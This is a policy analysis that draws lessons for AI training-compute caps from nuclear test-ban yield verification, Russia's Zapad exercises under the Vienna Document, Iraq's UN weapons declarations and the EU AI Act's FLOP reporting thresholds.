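Under a new protocol in 1990, the right to measure a test depended on its planned yield. The testing country had to say only whether that yield exceeded 35 kilotons and whether it exceeded 50, not the yield itself.

| Planned yield | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
| 35 kilotons or less | normally nothing at the site |
| Above 35, up to 50 | inspect the site and the rock |
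| Above 50 | measure the yield hydrodynamically or inspect the site, and also measure it from seismic stations in the testing country |

The 50-kiloton line for measurement is a third of the limit, and CORRTEX had a claimed error factor of 1.3 above that yield. At the lower line of 35 kilotons, inspectors could check the geological data the testing country had supplied. Those data affect the accuracy of a seismic estimate.

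For a test planned for 1 December that exceeded 50 kilotons, the procedure was as follows:

1. By 1 June of the previous year, the testing country states how many tests above 35 and above 50 kilotons it plans for the calendar year.
2. By 15 May, at least 200 days before the test, it gives the date, location, depth and rock type, and states whether the planned yield exceeds each line.
3. Within 20 days, the other country says which measurements or inspections it will carry out.
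4. If it chooses hydrodynamic measurement, the testing country supplies detailed geology, the dimensions of the hole and drawings of the outside of the device's canister by 3 August, 120 days before the test.
5. The visiting team installs its cables in the parallel hole. The test cannot take place until at least six days after workers have filled the part of the hole where the measurement takes place.
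6. At least 48 hours ahead, the testing country gives the planned time to the second. The device explodes, and the team records the shock wave and calculates the yield.

The testing country keeps control of the test throughout, and does not have to postpone it if the visitors' equipment fails.

The drafters also anticipated several ways around the rules. For example, if a country raised a test's planned yield from below 50 kilotons to above it, the other could reconsider whether to measure the test, and if it chose to, the test had to wait another 180 days. A country could still understate the yield and never correct it. But a test declared as at most 50 kilotons would have to be more than three times as large to break the 150-kiloton limit. Even if estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2, a 150-kiloton explosion would be estimated at 50 or less only about once in a thousand tests, so the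 declaration made a serious breach much easier to demonstrate.

A country also could not keep foreign technicians away by holding every test at 49 kilotons. If it carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of that year's largest tests. From the sixth year, the minimum was one measurement a year. Two measurements a year would also have provided ten calibration points over the first five years.

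The protocol counts explosions as a single test if they take place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across, and it adds their yields together. It treats every underground nuclear explosion at a test site as a weapon test, whatever its stated purpose.

### What ended the dispute

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes ratification to the success of the joint experiment. That is plausible, but seismologists had explained most of the apparent violations before the experiment, and Livermore had reported its findings more than a year earlier. The experiment let both governments measure a yield for themselves, which was more persuasive to people who distrusted the geological argument.

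Politics determined when foreign teams could measure a test. The technique dated from the mid-1970s, and the 1974 protocol had already provided for calibration explosions, but no foreign team measured a test until 1988. By then the Soviet Union had become willing to admit them, and the administration had become willing to seek ratification of a treaty it had called unverifiable. The administration's stated policy throughout was that the United States needed to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence, and a 150-kiloton limit allowed testing to continue.

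Advance notice contributed less to the settlement. Teams needed it to drill a hole and lay a cable, but a promise to announce tests would not have corrected the bias. There was also little chance to see whether the 1990 notice system worked, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the treaty took effect. American teams never measured a Soviet test under the protocol.

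### What does not carry over to training runs

Seismometers on other continents detect a 150-kiloton explosion whether or not anyone declares it, so under the nuclear treaty a government could compare a declaration with its own seismic record. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites may show that a data centre exists, and power records may show that it is busy, but neither reveals whether it is training one large model or serving thousands of customers. An AI inspectorate might therefore never learn of an undeclared run.

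Calibration could still help where inspectors have access. They could ask a data centre to run a workload with a known number of operations, compare that number with their estimate and correct their assumption about utilisation. But a developer can change its software, number format and chips between runs, whereas the Soviet government could not change the rock under Kazakhstan between tests. A developer could also deliberately run the calibration workload inefficiently. If inspectors measured utilisation at 25 per cent and the real run achieved 50, they would estimate half of its true compute. Calibration would be harder to manipulate if inspectors chose which of the developer's own large runs to use, much as the protocol let the other country choose among the largest tests.

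The two governments also agreed on what yield meant. An explosion lasts only a fraction of a second, so a rule based on distance and time could determine which explosions counted as one test. By contrast, a developer can pause a training run for a month and resume it in another country, and rule-makers still disagree about which operations count as part of a run.

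## Military exercises in Europe and troop numbers kept below the observation threshold

European governments promise to announce their larger military exercises in advance and to let foreign observers attend the largest. But an exercise can last for weeks, involve several armies and spread across training grounds in more than one country, so it may be unclear where it begins and ends. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared an exercise of 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. Other governments' estimates ran as high as 240,000. Much of the difference came from disagreement about which troops belonged to the exercise.

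### Notification at 9,000 troops, observers at 13,000

The rules are in the Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly all European countries. It dates from 1990 and covers Europe as far east as the Urals, as well as Central Asia. According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on the current version, its commitments are politically binding. The agreement is not a treaty, so a state that ignores it breaks a political commitment but does not violate international law.

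The 1999 version (reproduced by the archive CVCE, 2005) sets the thresholds below, and the 2011 revision kept the same troop numbers. Reaching any one figure in a column is enough to meet its threshold. The last column shows what Russia and Belarus declared for the 2017 exercise, Zapad ("West").

| | Notify other states at | Invite observers at | Declared for Zapad 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 | 12,700 |
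| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 | 250 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 | 430 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 | 200 |

The state that hosts an exercise must notify all the others at least 42 days before it starts, even if none of its own forces take part. The duty applies only if the troops are organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Landings from the sea and parachute assaults have lower thresholds, of 3,000 troops for notice and 3,500 for observers.

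The declaration band for troops is narrow, since the observation threshold is only 1.4 times the notice threshold. Armoured vehicles and artillery have no band, because both duties begin at the same number. Observation is a much heavier duty than notice. Litzenberger (2017), who had just finished three years as deputy head of the US mission to NATO, explains in *Beyond Zapad 2017* that the host must give observers briefings, chances to talk to soldiers and flights over the area for as long as the exercise stays above the threshold.

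If the troops involved in an exercise get no advance warning, a state has to announce it only when it starts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), which instructs American commanders, applies this exemption even if a higher headquarters planned the exercise in advance. Under this guidance, other states may observe such an exercise only after its first 72 hours.

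### Russian exercises below the line

NATO officials told Litzenberger that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. NATO (2017) lists the main annual exercises since 2008, six of which took place in Russia's western and southern military districts, near Ukraine, Georgia and NATO members.

| Year | Exercise | Troops Russia announced | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
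| 2008 | Kavkaz | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 2009 | Zapad | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| 2012 | Kavkaz | 8,000 | none given |
| 2013 | Zapad | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| 2016 | Kavkaz | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| 2017 | Zapad | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Four of the six announced figures lie between the two thresholds, within about 1,100 of the upper one, and the other two fall below both. In the central and eastern districts, which NATO describes as outside the Document's area, Russia announced 95,000 troops in 2015 and 100,000 in 2014. The comparison is imperfect because the central district extends west of the Urals. Six exercises are also too few for the bunching calculation that economists apply to company mergers. Still, Russia was apparently willing to publish large numbers where they created no duty to admit observers.

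Some of the small figures may have been accurate. The estimate for Zapad 2009 is only 1,100 above the announced number, and the estimate for a 2011 exercise in the central district equals the announced number. But there is little doubt that the 2008 figures were too low. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper at the time that they were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers.

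Russia's explanation for 2016 relies on counting only the troops involved at any one time. The state news agency TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but no more than 12,500 at the same time in the southern area. The Document's notification rule also counts troops this way, so a state can train 12,000 soldiers one week and a different 12,000 the next without reaching 13,000.

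States can also avoid giving early notice by using the exemption for surprise exercises. By November 2017, Russia's armed forces had held 24 large surprise exercises, according to the chief of its General Staff, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. One of that size, in February 2014, helped to hide the occupation of Crimea. A compute treaty that let developers report unplanned training runs only after they began would create a similar loophole, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a run was planned.

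### Zapad 2017

The exercise ran from 14 to 20 September. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks the official total down into 7,200 Belarusian troops, 3,000 Russians sent to Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus, with 10,200 troops on its territory, had to notify the OSCE and did. Russia gave no notice, because the part on its own territory involved far fewer than 9,000 troops.

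Before the 2017 Zapad exercise, Poland's general staff estimated that Russia had mobilised about 100,000 troops. Lithuania estimated 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. *Zapad-2017*, an analysis by the Russian military specialist Igor Sutyagin for the London defence institute RUSI, put the number at 65,000 to 70,000 by adding up identifiable units. The calculation has three main parts of varying quality.

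Sutyagin began with the equipment Russia declared for the 2,500 troops on its own soil, which was 110 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 50 artillery pieces. That closely matches the equipment of a tank regiment of 1,950 people, a motorised-rifle regiment of 2,525 and a reconnaissance battalion of 236, or about 4,700 people in all. Adding the 10,200 in Belarus gives 14,900, which is above the observation threshold. This is the most damaging figure for Russia because it counts only the announced exercise and uses Russia's own equipment numbers. But it assumes that the units came at close to full strength, and a regiment can bring most of its tanks while leaving many of its soldiers at home.

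Russia's defence ministry had ordered 4,162 railway carriages to carry equipment to and from Belarus, compared with 50 the year before. From this, Sutyagin concluded that a tank division of about 9,600 people was on its way there. He was probably wrong. NATO's assessment after the exercise put about 12,000 troops in Belarus, which is close to the official 10,200 and too few to include an extra division.

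The largest part, about 41,000 troops, consisted of two army corps and airborne forces that Russia had not announced as participants. These troops clearly existed, but the question was whether they were taking part in Zapad or in separate exercises at the same time.

### One exercise or several

Whether Russia and Belarus owed other states an invitation therefore depends on how much of the activity counts as a single exercise.

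| What counts as the exercise | Declared | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in Belarus | 10,200 | about 12,000 (NATO) |
| The announced exercise in both countries | 12,700 | 14,900 (RUSI) |
| All the activity that outsiders linked to Zapad | none | 48,000 (The Strategist) to 70,000 (NATO) |

On the narrowest definition, even NATO's estimate is below the observation threshold of 13,000 troops. On the widest definition, even the low estimate of 48,000 in *Zapad 2017*, published in an Australian policy institute's The Strategist, is more than three times the threshold.

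The Document applies its thresholds to forces in an exercise "conducted as a single activity" under a single operational command. The American guidance adds that a single activity is "self-contained" and that a commander should test each exercise in a series separately, which seems to support Russia. But the guidance defines the single command as the headquarters with authority to assign missions to the forces in the field, and a Russian headquarters may have had that authority over much more than the announced exercise. Sutyagin mentions reports that a mobile command post of the Russian General Staff had arrived in Belarus.

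NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, argued that "all these activities together constituted a single strategic exercise". During the same week, Russian forces practised defending Moscow against cruise missiles, and the Northern Fleet simulated a nuclear missile launch from a submarine. Afterwards the commander of the Russian army, General Salyukov, told TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and that it had taken place on many ranges. His statement strongly supports NATO's view, although a general can call several drills one exercise without meaning that a single headquarters ran them.

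Location can't determine whether troops belong to the same exercise. According to RUSI's *RDS Special*, the announced exercise alone covered six ranges in Belarus, two in western Russia and one in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of the country. Russia and Belarus counted the troops at all these ranges together to reach 12,700, so they accepted that troops on separate ranges in two countries could belong to one exercise.

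Russia holds the orders that would show who commanded whom. A notice must describe how an exercise relates to others that require notice, but it need not mention smaller ones. A state that divides a large exercise into parts of fewer than 9,000 troops therefore does not have to disclose the connection. Any government worried about unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, due within 48 hours, and then for a meeting within another 48, but the other state does not have to prove what it says.

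The United States also had reasons to want a narrow definition. Its guidance excludes troops who remain in their garrisons, and the stated reason is to protect its ability to use bases in Europe as a staging area for crises elsewhere. A definition that automatically counted all simultaneous activities together would have covered some American movements too.

The Russian record is more relevant to a compute cap than the behaviour of companies near a filing threshold, because in this case a government was avoiding the duty. Russia's announced troop numbers clustered below the level that would have brought foreign observers, even though larger exercises would have been permitted. A state with something to hide would have more reason to divide its activity if the upper threshold were a ban. Any draft AI treaty therefore needs to define a single training run as carefully as it chooses the number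 of FLOP. The general's remark also suggests that a treaty should not rely on what each government calls a run.

### Voluntary briefings and inflated estimates

Russia shared some information that it claimed it did not have to share. It briefed NATO before the exercise, and the German broadcaster DW reports that NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, welcomed the voluntary disclosure of troops, planes and ships. He added that past exercises gave him every reason to expect more troops than the official number. Russia also invited foreign military attachés to a visitors' day near St Petersburg. The Vienna Document encourages states to invite observers to exercises that require notice but fall below the observation threshold, and the host decides the arrangements.

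Litzenberger calls these visits window dressing. A one-day event lets the host choose what visitors see, while full observation would last as long as the exercise stayed above the threshold. In 2016 Russia held the briefing for its Kavkaz exercise in Crimea, so NATO attachés stayed away rather than appear to accept the annexation. A pro-Kremlin website then published a photograph from an older event, implying that they had attended.

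The higher estimates also have problems. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reported in October that NATO put the number at nearly 100,000, from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, objected to what NATO countries were counting. By December, NATO had lowered the estimate to between 60,000 and 70,000 in its own article. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, told The Globe Post that the numbers varied partly because Zapad was a series of simultaneous drills. The Document leaves out independent air and naval manoeuvres, while NATO's description of the wider exercise includes submarines, naval battles and test launches of missiles. NATO acknowledged that some of the missile tests may have been unrelated to Zapad. NATO's total therefore can't be compared directly with the threshold of 13,000.

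Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, had also said that she expected 100,000 troops. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* suggests that she had taken the top of a range in her briefings, and notes that Russian media used such claims to mock Western fears. It also says the official claim that the exercise stayed below 13,000 was false. Both criticisms seem fair. Without observers, an outside government had to estimate troop numbers from railway orders and regimental tables, and its errors gave Russia a reason to dismiss the whole complaint. NATO replied that states in the Vienna Document should not have to estimate the size of each other's exercises.

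### The Document since 2017

For Zapad 2021, Russia's defence ministry announced about 200,000 participants at ranges in Russia and Belarus. Russia was clearly not hiding the overall scale, so any argument about the threshold had to be about which troops counted together. Russia invaded Ukraine five months later. Zapad 2025 was much smaller, at least in Belarus, where officials put the number at roughly 13,000 and said they had scaled the exercise down and moved it further from the western border. That rounded figure is too imprecise to show which side of the observation threshold the exercise was on.

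The Document remains in force, but its value between Russia and NATO is doubtful. The Belarusian state agency's report *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025) describes a voluntary notice of a surprise exercise, so at least one party to the Zapad dispute was still using the Document in February 2025. In September 2026 the Russian delegate to the military talks in Vienna, Yulia Zhdanova, accused Western states of ending a series of OSCE agreements, according to the Serbian newspaper report *Zapad se zaglavljuje u militarizaciji*.

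In 2012 members of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly proposed that states lower the thresholds at which they notify each other (*Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary-general suggested a broader change. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* reports that he wanted states to maintain a shared, current picture of military activity rather than exchange historical data, and to discourage deliberate ambiguity rather than only limit troop numbers.

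Russia's Tsentr-2026 exercise shows that lowering the threshold might achieve little by itself. President Putin said that 47,000 troops were training at 11 ranges and on the Caspian Sea, with about 6,000 at the range that hosted the final stage, as the Montenegrin news site Mondo reports in *Neću oklijevati da upotrijebim nuklearno oružje*. Delegations from 55 countries attended as observers. Much of the exercise may have been outside the Document's area, but the same calculation would apply inside it. If each range counted as a separate exercise, the average would be about 4,300 troops, which is below even a notification threshold of 4,500. If all troops under one command counted together, the existing threshold of 9,000 would be low enough to require notice.

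## Iraq's weapons declarations, 1991 to 2003

Under the Vienna Document, a government that answers a question about its exercises does not have to prove its answer. After the Gulf War of 1991, by contrast, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and convince inspectors that the declaration was complete. Iraq never convinced them, because its early declarations were false and it had few records to prove that it had later destroyed its weapons. Iraq was allowed no chemical or biological weapons at all, so there was no declaration band, but the case shows what can happen when the declaring side must prove its account and cannot.

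### The ceasefire terms

UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up any work on nuclear weapons and accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Within fifteen days it had to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything covered, including factories and laboratories. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declarations and could choose further sites to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the same task for nuclear work. In August 1991 the Council demanded full disclosure of all aspects of the programmes, which meant Iraq also had to account for its past weapons work.

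The ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all these steps. The sanctions therefore stayed in place if inspectors were left in doubt, for example about what had happened to a stock of nerve agent.

### Declarations that kept changing

Iraq kept some of its weapons for about two months after the resolution. Its officials later said this was because they thought the country's existence was threatened. This account comes from *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that succeeded UNSCOM. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the arms industry, ordered the destruction of the remaining weapons and agents. Iraq reported that its staff did this that summer without the inspectors the resolution required, and also destroyed most of the paperwork. Its stated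 reason was that the items would "complicate matters and prolong the process".

Iraq hid its biological programme altogether and converted its main factory, Al Hakam, into a civilian plant. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of the programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but it denied putting them into weapons. The next month Kamal defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and later declared bombs and missile warheads filled with anthrax.

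The amount of the nerve agent VX that Iraq admitted making also grew, from grams before 1995 to 0.26 tonnes in March 1995 and eventually 3.9 tonnes. In 1997 inspectors learned that Iraq had removed 187 pieces of glass chemical equipment from a weapons plant before the first inspections. The inspectors left in December 1998 with many questions unanswered.

### What counted as a further breach

In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Resolution 1441, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), required, within 30 days, a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" that also covered civilian chemical and biological work. False statements or omissions in the declaration, combined with a failure to comply and cooperate fully, would be a further material breach. A material breach is a violation serious enough to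 give the other side legal grounds to suspend its own obligations, which here included the ceasefire.

The word "and" in Resolution 1441 suggests that a faulty declaration counted as a further material breach only if Iraq also failed to cooperate. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) advised the Vice President's lawyer that false statements or omissions would be a further material breach "by themselves". A United Nations press release also left out the failure to cooperate. A later US-British draft resolution, published by CBS News, alleged both a false declaration and a failure to cooperate, but it never came to a vote.

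Under the Justice Department's reading, a government could be in breach over an omission even if it gave inspectors everything they asked for. The stricter reading would let a government file a misleading declaration and still avoid a breach by giving inspectors access. Under either reading, the Council had to meet and assess any reported breach. Its members disagreed about which violations might justify force.

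### The December 2002 declaration

Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages on 7 December, a day before the deadline. It denied having any banned weapons when the inspectors left in 1998, or making any since. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, gave a first assessment in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 2002). He reported that the biological part was essentially a reorganised version of a 1997 declaration, and that the chemical part was based on one from 1996. Most questions remained open because Iraq had not supported its account with evidence, and only a few because other evidence contradicted it.

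The inspectors' method was a material balance:

unaccounted for = (produced + imported) − (used + verifiably destroyed)

An error in any of these figures changes the result. The main gaps were in the accounts of two agents, a type of bomb and the nutrients used to grow bacteria:

| Item | Iraq's account | Inspectors' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres produced | equipment that could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres |
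| VX | 3.9 tonnes produced, of poor quality | capacity for perhaps 50 to 100 tonnes, of uncertain quality |
| Chemical bombs | 19,500 used from 1983 to 1988 | an Iraqi Air Force document recording 13,000 |
| Growth media | no mention in 2002 of an import of about 650 kg | Iraq's own 1999 submission, which listed it |

The anthrax and VX figures are estimates of what Iraq could have produced, so subtracting the declared amounts does not give the size of a hidden stock. The bomb figures leave 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have kept those bombs, or the Air Force document might have omitted some that Iraq had dropped. In March 2003 UNMOVIC was still asking for the name of the officer who had compiled the document.

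Iraq's omission of the growth media import looked deliberate. Blix (2003) noted in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that Iraq had resubmitted the 1999 document without the table showing the import and had renumbered the pages. But the inspectors already had the table, so the omission concealed little from them.

### A missile near its limit

Iraq's missiles had a numerical limit, a range of 150 kilometres, which makes them the closest parallel to a compute cap. Iraq declared that its Al Samoud missile had exceeded the limit in 13 flight tests, with the longest reaching 183 kilometres, but argued that the finished version would stay below it.

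In February 2003 experts from several countries met for two days and concluded unanimously, from Iraq's data, that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying the missiles under UN supervision on 1 March. The experts wanted clearer data before deciding on a second missile, the Al Fatah, which had flown 161 kilometres in a test. They could settle the Al Samoud 2 question quickly because the missiles still existed and Iraq had supplied the test results. The anthrax dispute, by contrast, was about liquid that Iraq claimed to have poured away twelve years earlier.

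### "Unaccounted for" and "exists"

Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, used the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent to explain the distinction. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he told the Council, though he did not exclude the possibility. Iraq had asked for a presumption of innocence in January, but Blix refused to presume either that it possessed banned weapons or that it did not.

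The U.S. State Department was less careful in *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002). It started from UNSCOM's finding that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for at least 2,160 kilograms of growth media, and calculated that this was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, along with quantities of two other agents. It then asked why Iraq's declaration left out "these dangerous agents". The question assumed that the anthrax existed, although the media could have spoiled, or Iraq could have lost it or used it for something else.

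UNMOVIC's own working document went further than Blix did in public. It reached a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had escaped destruction and might still exist. The argument went as follows:

- UNMOVIC had information that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent during the war than it had declared. Two plants could have made that much anthrax in the first two weeks of 1991.
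- It also had information that Iraq had stored about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war.
- Iraq claimed to have destroyed its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. But staff there had been removing traces of the weapons programme since June, when inspectors might have arrived at any time, so it would have made little sense to bring anthrax back.
- The declared destruction therefore probably did not happen, and the anthrax might have survived.

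Each step except the last is a reasonable inference from the evidence UNMOVIC described. If Iraq gave a false place and date for the destruction, its account deserved less trust, but Iraq could still have destroyed the anthrax somewhere else.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. In its main report in 2004, the group said it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and saw no credible sign that Iraq had made more afterwards. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent in 1991 and 1992, but the group lacked the evidence to document this fully.

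The group also reported that members of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's main palaces and had been too frightened to tell the government. If so, UNMOVIC was right to doubt the official account of Al Hakam, even though the anthrax was gone. The government may not have known enough to declare the truth.

### Was it reasonable to make Iraq prove its account?

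The burden of proof fell on Iraq for good reasons. It had used chemical weapons against Iran, hidden its biological programme for four years and admitted its VX production in stages. It controlled the archives and the staff, while inspectors could search only the places they knew about. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, argued that a court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons if there is too little evidence, but that a state which has used such weapons must present solid evidence to restore confidence. Budgets, production records, transport notes or interviews with staff who were free to talk could have helped.

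Much of what the inspectors wanted was evidence that particular events had happened, such as the destruction of chemicals. Such evidence is easier to give than proof that no weapons exist anywhere in a large country, because destroying tonnes of chemicals takes people, vehicles and a site. In February 2003 Iraq named 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction of 1991, and it could have named them years earlier. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and convinced the IAEA through two years of full cooperation. South Africa could also show inspectors the operating records of the plant that had enriched its uranium.

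Other demands were very hard to meet after a decade. UNSCOM took samples where Iraq had reportedly dumped VX and found breakdown products of VX, but could not tell how much had been there. In 2003 Iraq proposed a new way to measure the amount. UNMOVIC doubted that the result would be accurate enough, and said the main question was whether the VX had been pure and stable enough to store.

Disclosure could also make Iraq's position worse. An UNSCOM inspector found the Air Force document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from her. When Iraq later handed it over, it supported the suspicion that bombs were missing. Finding the 187 pieces of equipment also reduced UNSCOM's confidence in everything else Iraq had declared. UNSCOM's reaction was rational, but a government that expects to lose trust each time it corrects a declaration has a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

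The standard of proof was also unclear. UNMOVIC listed actions that Iraq could take on each of 29 groups of issues, partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the old ones. But the list was dated 6 March 2003, thirteen days before the war began, and in many entries UNMOVIC simply asked for "credible evidence". UNSCOM had already set out many of the questions in 1999. Blix (2003) recounts in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that he presented a draft work programme to the Council on the day the war began, when all his inspectors had already left Iraq.

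Missing evidence was only part of the reason Iraq failed to convince the inspectors. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe he might still have banned weapons. Continued sanctions and inspections were a reasonable response to that ambiguity, although the sanctions severely harmed ordinary Iraqis. UNMOVIC thought long-term monitoring could in some cases compensate for questions that nobody could resolve. The missing records justified suspicion and further monitoring, but they were poor evidence that weapons existed. The Iraqi case does not settle whether states should have to prove compliance in general, or with rules on AI training in particular.

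### Records that could have settled the dispute

Even a partial record made at the time could be useful. In about 1992 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 20 tonnes of MPF, an ingredient of nerve agents such as sarin, but a further 39 tonnes remained unaccounted for. Photographs of the cans from the destroyed batch showed leaks and corrosion, so UNMOVIC could conclude in 2003 that the missing MPF had probably become unusable.

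Resolving the VX dispute required a similar record of each batch, covering its quantity and purity, where and when Iraq destroyed it, and who was present. If Iraq had waited for international supervision under Resolution 687, inspectors could have measured and sampled the agent themselves, which would have produced a record like this. A certificate signed only by Iraqi officers would have been weaker evidence, but still better than people's memories twelve years later.

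Destruction records can't show how much material there was originally, so inspectors needed production logs and stock lists written before any dispute. UNSCOM accepted Al Hakam's annual report for 1990 as credible, and the report supported Iraq's figure for anthrax production that year. UNMOVIC asked for fermenter records to test Iraq's claim that production had stopped before January 1991.

Stock lists also had to be complete. As evidence that it had kept no VX, Iraq submitted inventories dating from around the end of 1990 that listed none. But it also claimed to have made 1.5 tonnes that year and to have destroyed it only in 1991. The inventories should have included that VX, either as the finished agent or as the chemical it was made from, so its absence made them poor evidence that nothing else was missing. A developer's list of its training runs would have the same weakness if it omitted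 a run the developer had admitted elsewhere.

Good records from 1991 might have resolved the questions about Iraq's anthrax and VX in the 1990s and removed one of the main obstacles to lifting the sanctions. It is less certain that they would have prevented the war, because the United States also relied on its own intelligence about what Iraq had done after 1998, which older records could not have confirmed or refuted. On nuclear weapons, the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues as of December 1998, and by March 2003 it had found no plausible indication that Iraq had revived its programme, though the American government continued to claim that it had.

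## Compute reporting thresholds already in AI law

AI laws are milder than the rules for Iraq, which had to account for weapons it was forbidden to own. A company that trains a very large model must notify a regulator or publish documents about its safety practices, and can then continue. No government has set a compute cap above these reporting thresholds, so they do not create a declaration band. But they are the source of most practical experience with rules that depend on a developer's own count of its training compute.

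### Two European lines, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act's definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's preamble, typically takes about that much compute. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

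An earlier draft suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission adopted the higher figure after deciding that the smallest models in its draft examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, and it can be wrong in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model trained with less than 10^23 can be if its abilities are unusually broad. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market, must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They do not have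 to give advance notice of a training run, and regulators see the documentation only if they ask for it.

Under the EU AI Act, reporting starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above that amount, the Act presumes, unless the provider shows otherwise, that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having "systemic risk" and requires its provider to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

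The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must do so when necessary to keep pace with the technology. As Ansari notes, the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, although the compute used for the largest systems has doubled about every six months.

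### Notice within two weeks

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model on 16,000 H100 chips for 60 days from 1 April. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, before training began. If the estimate were 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would not have to notify the Commission, but it would have to track its compute use during the run and for the rest of the model's life. If it later planned another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the expected total would pass 10^25 and the two-week notification period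 would start.

The notice must include the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider worked it out. The guidelines do not list the chips, dates or location of the run among the required details, although a regulator would need them to compare the declared number with activity at a data centre. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

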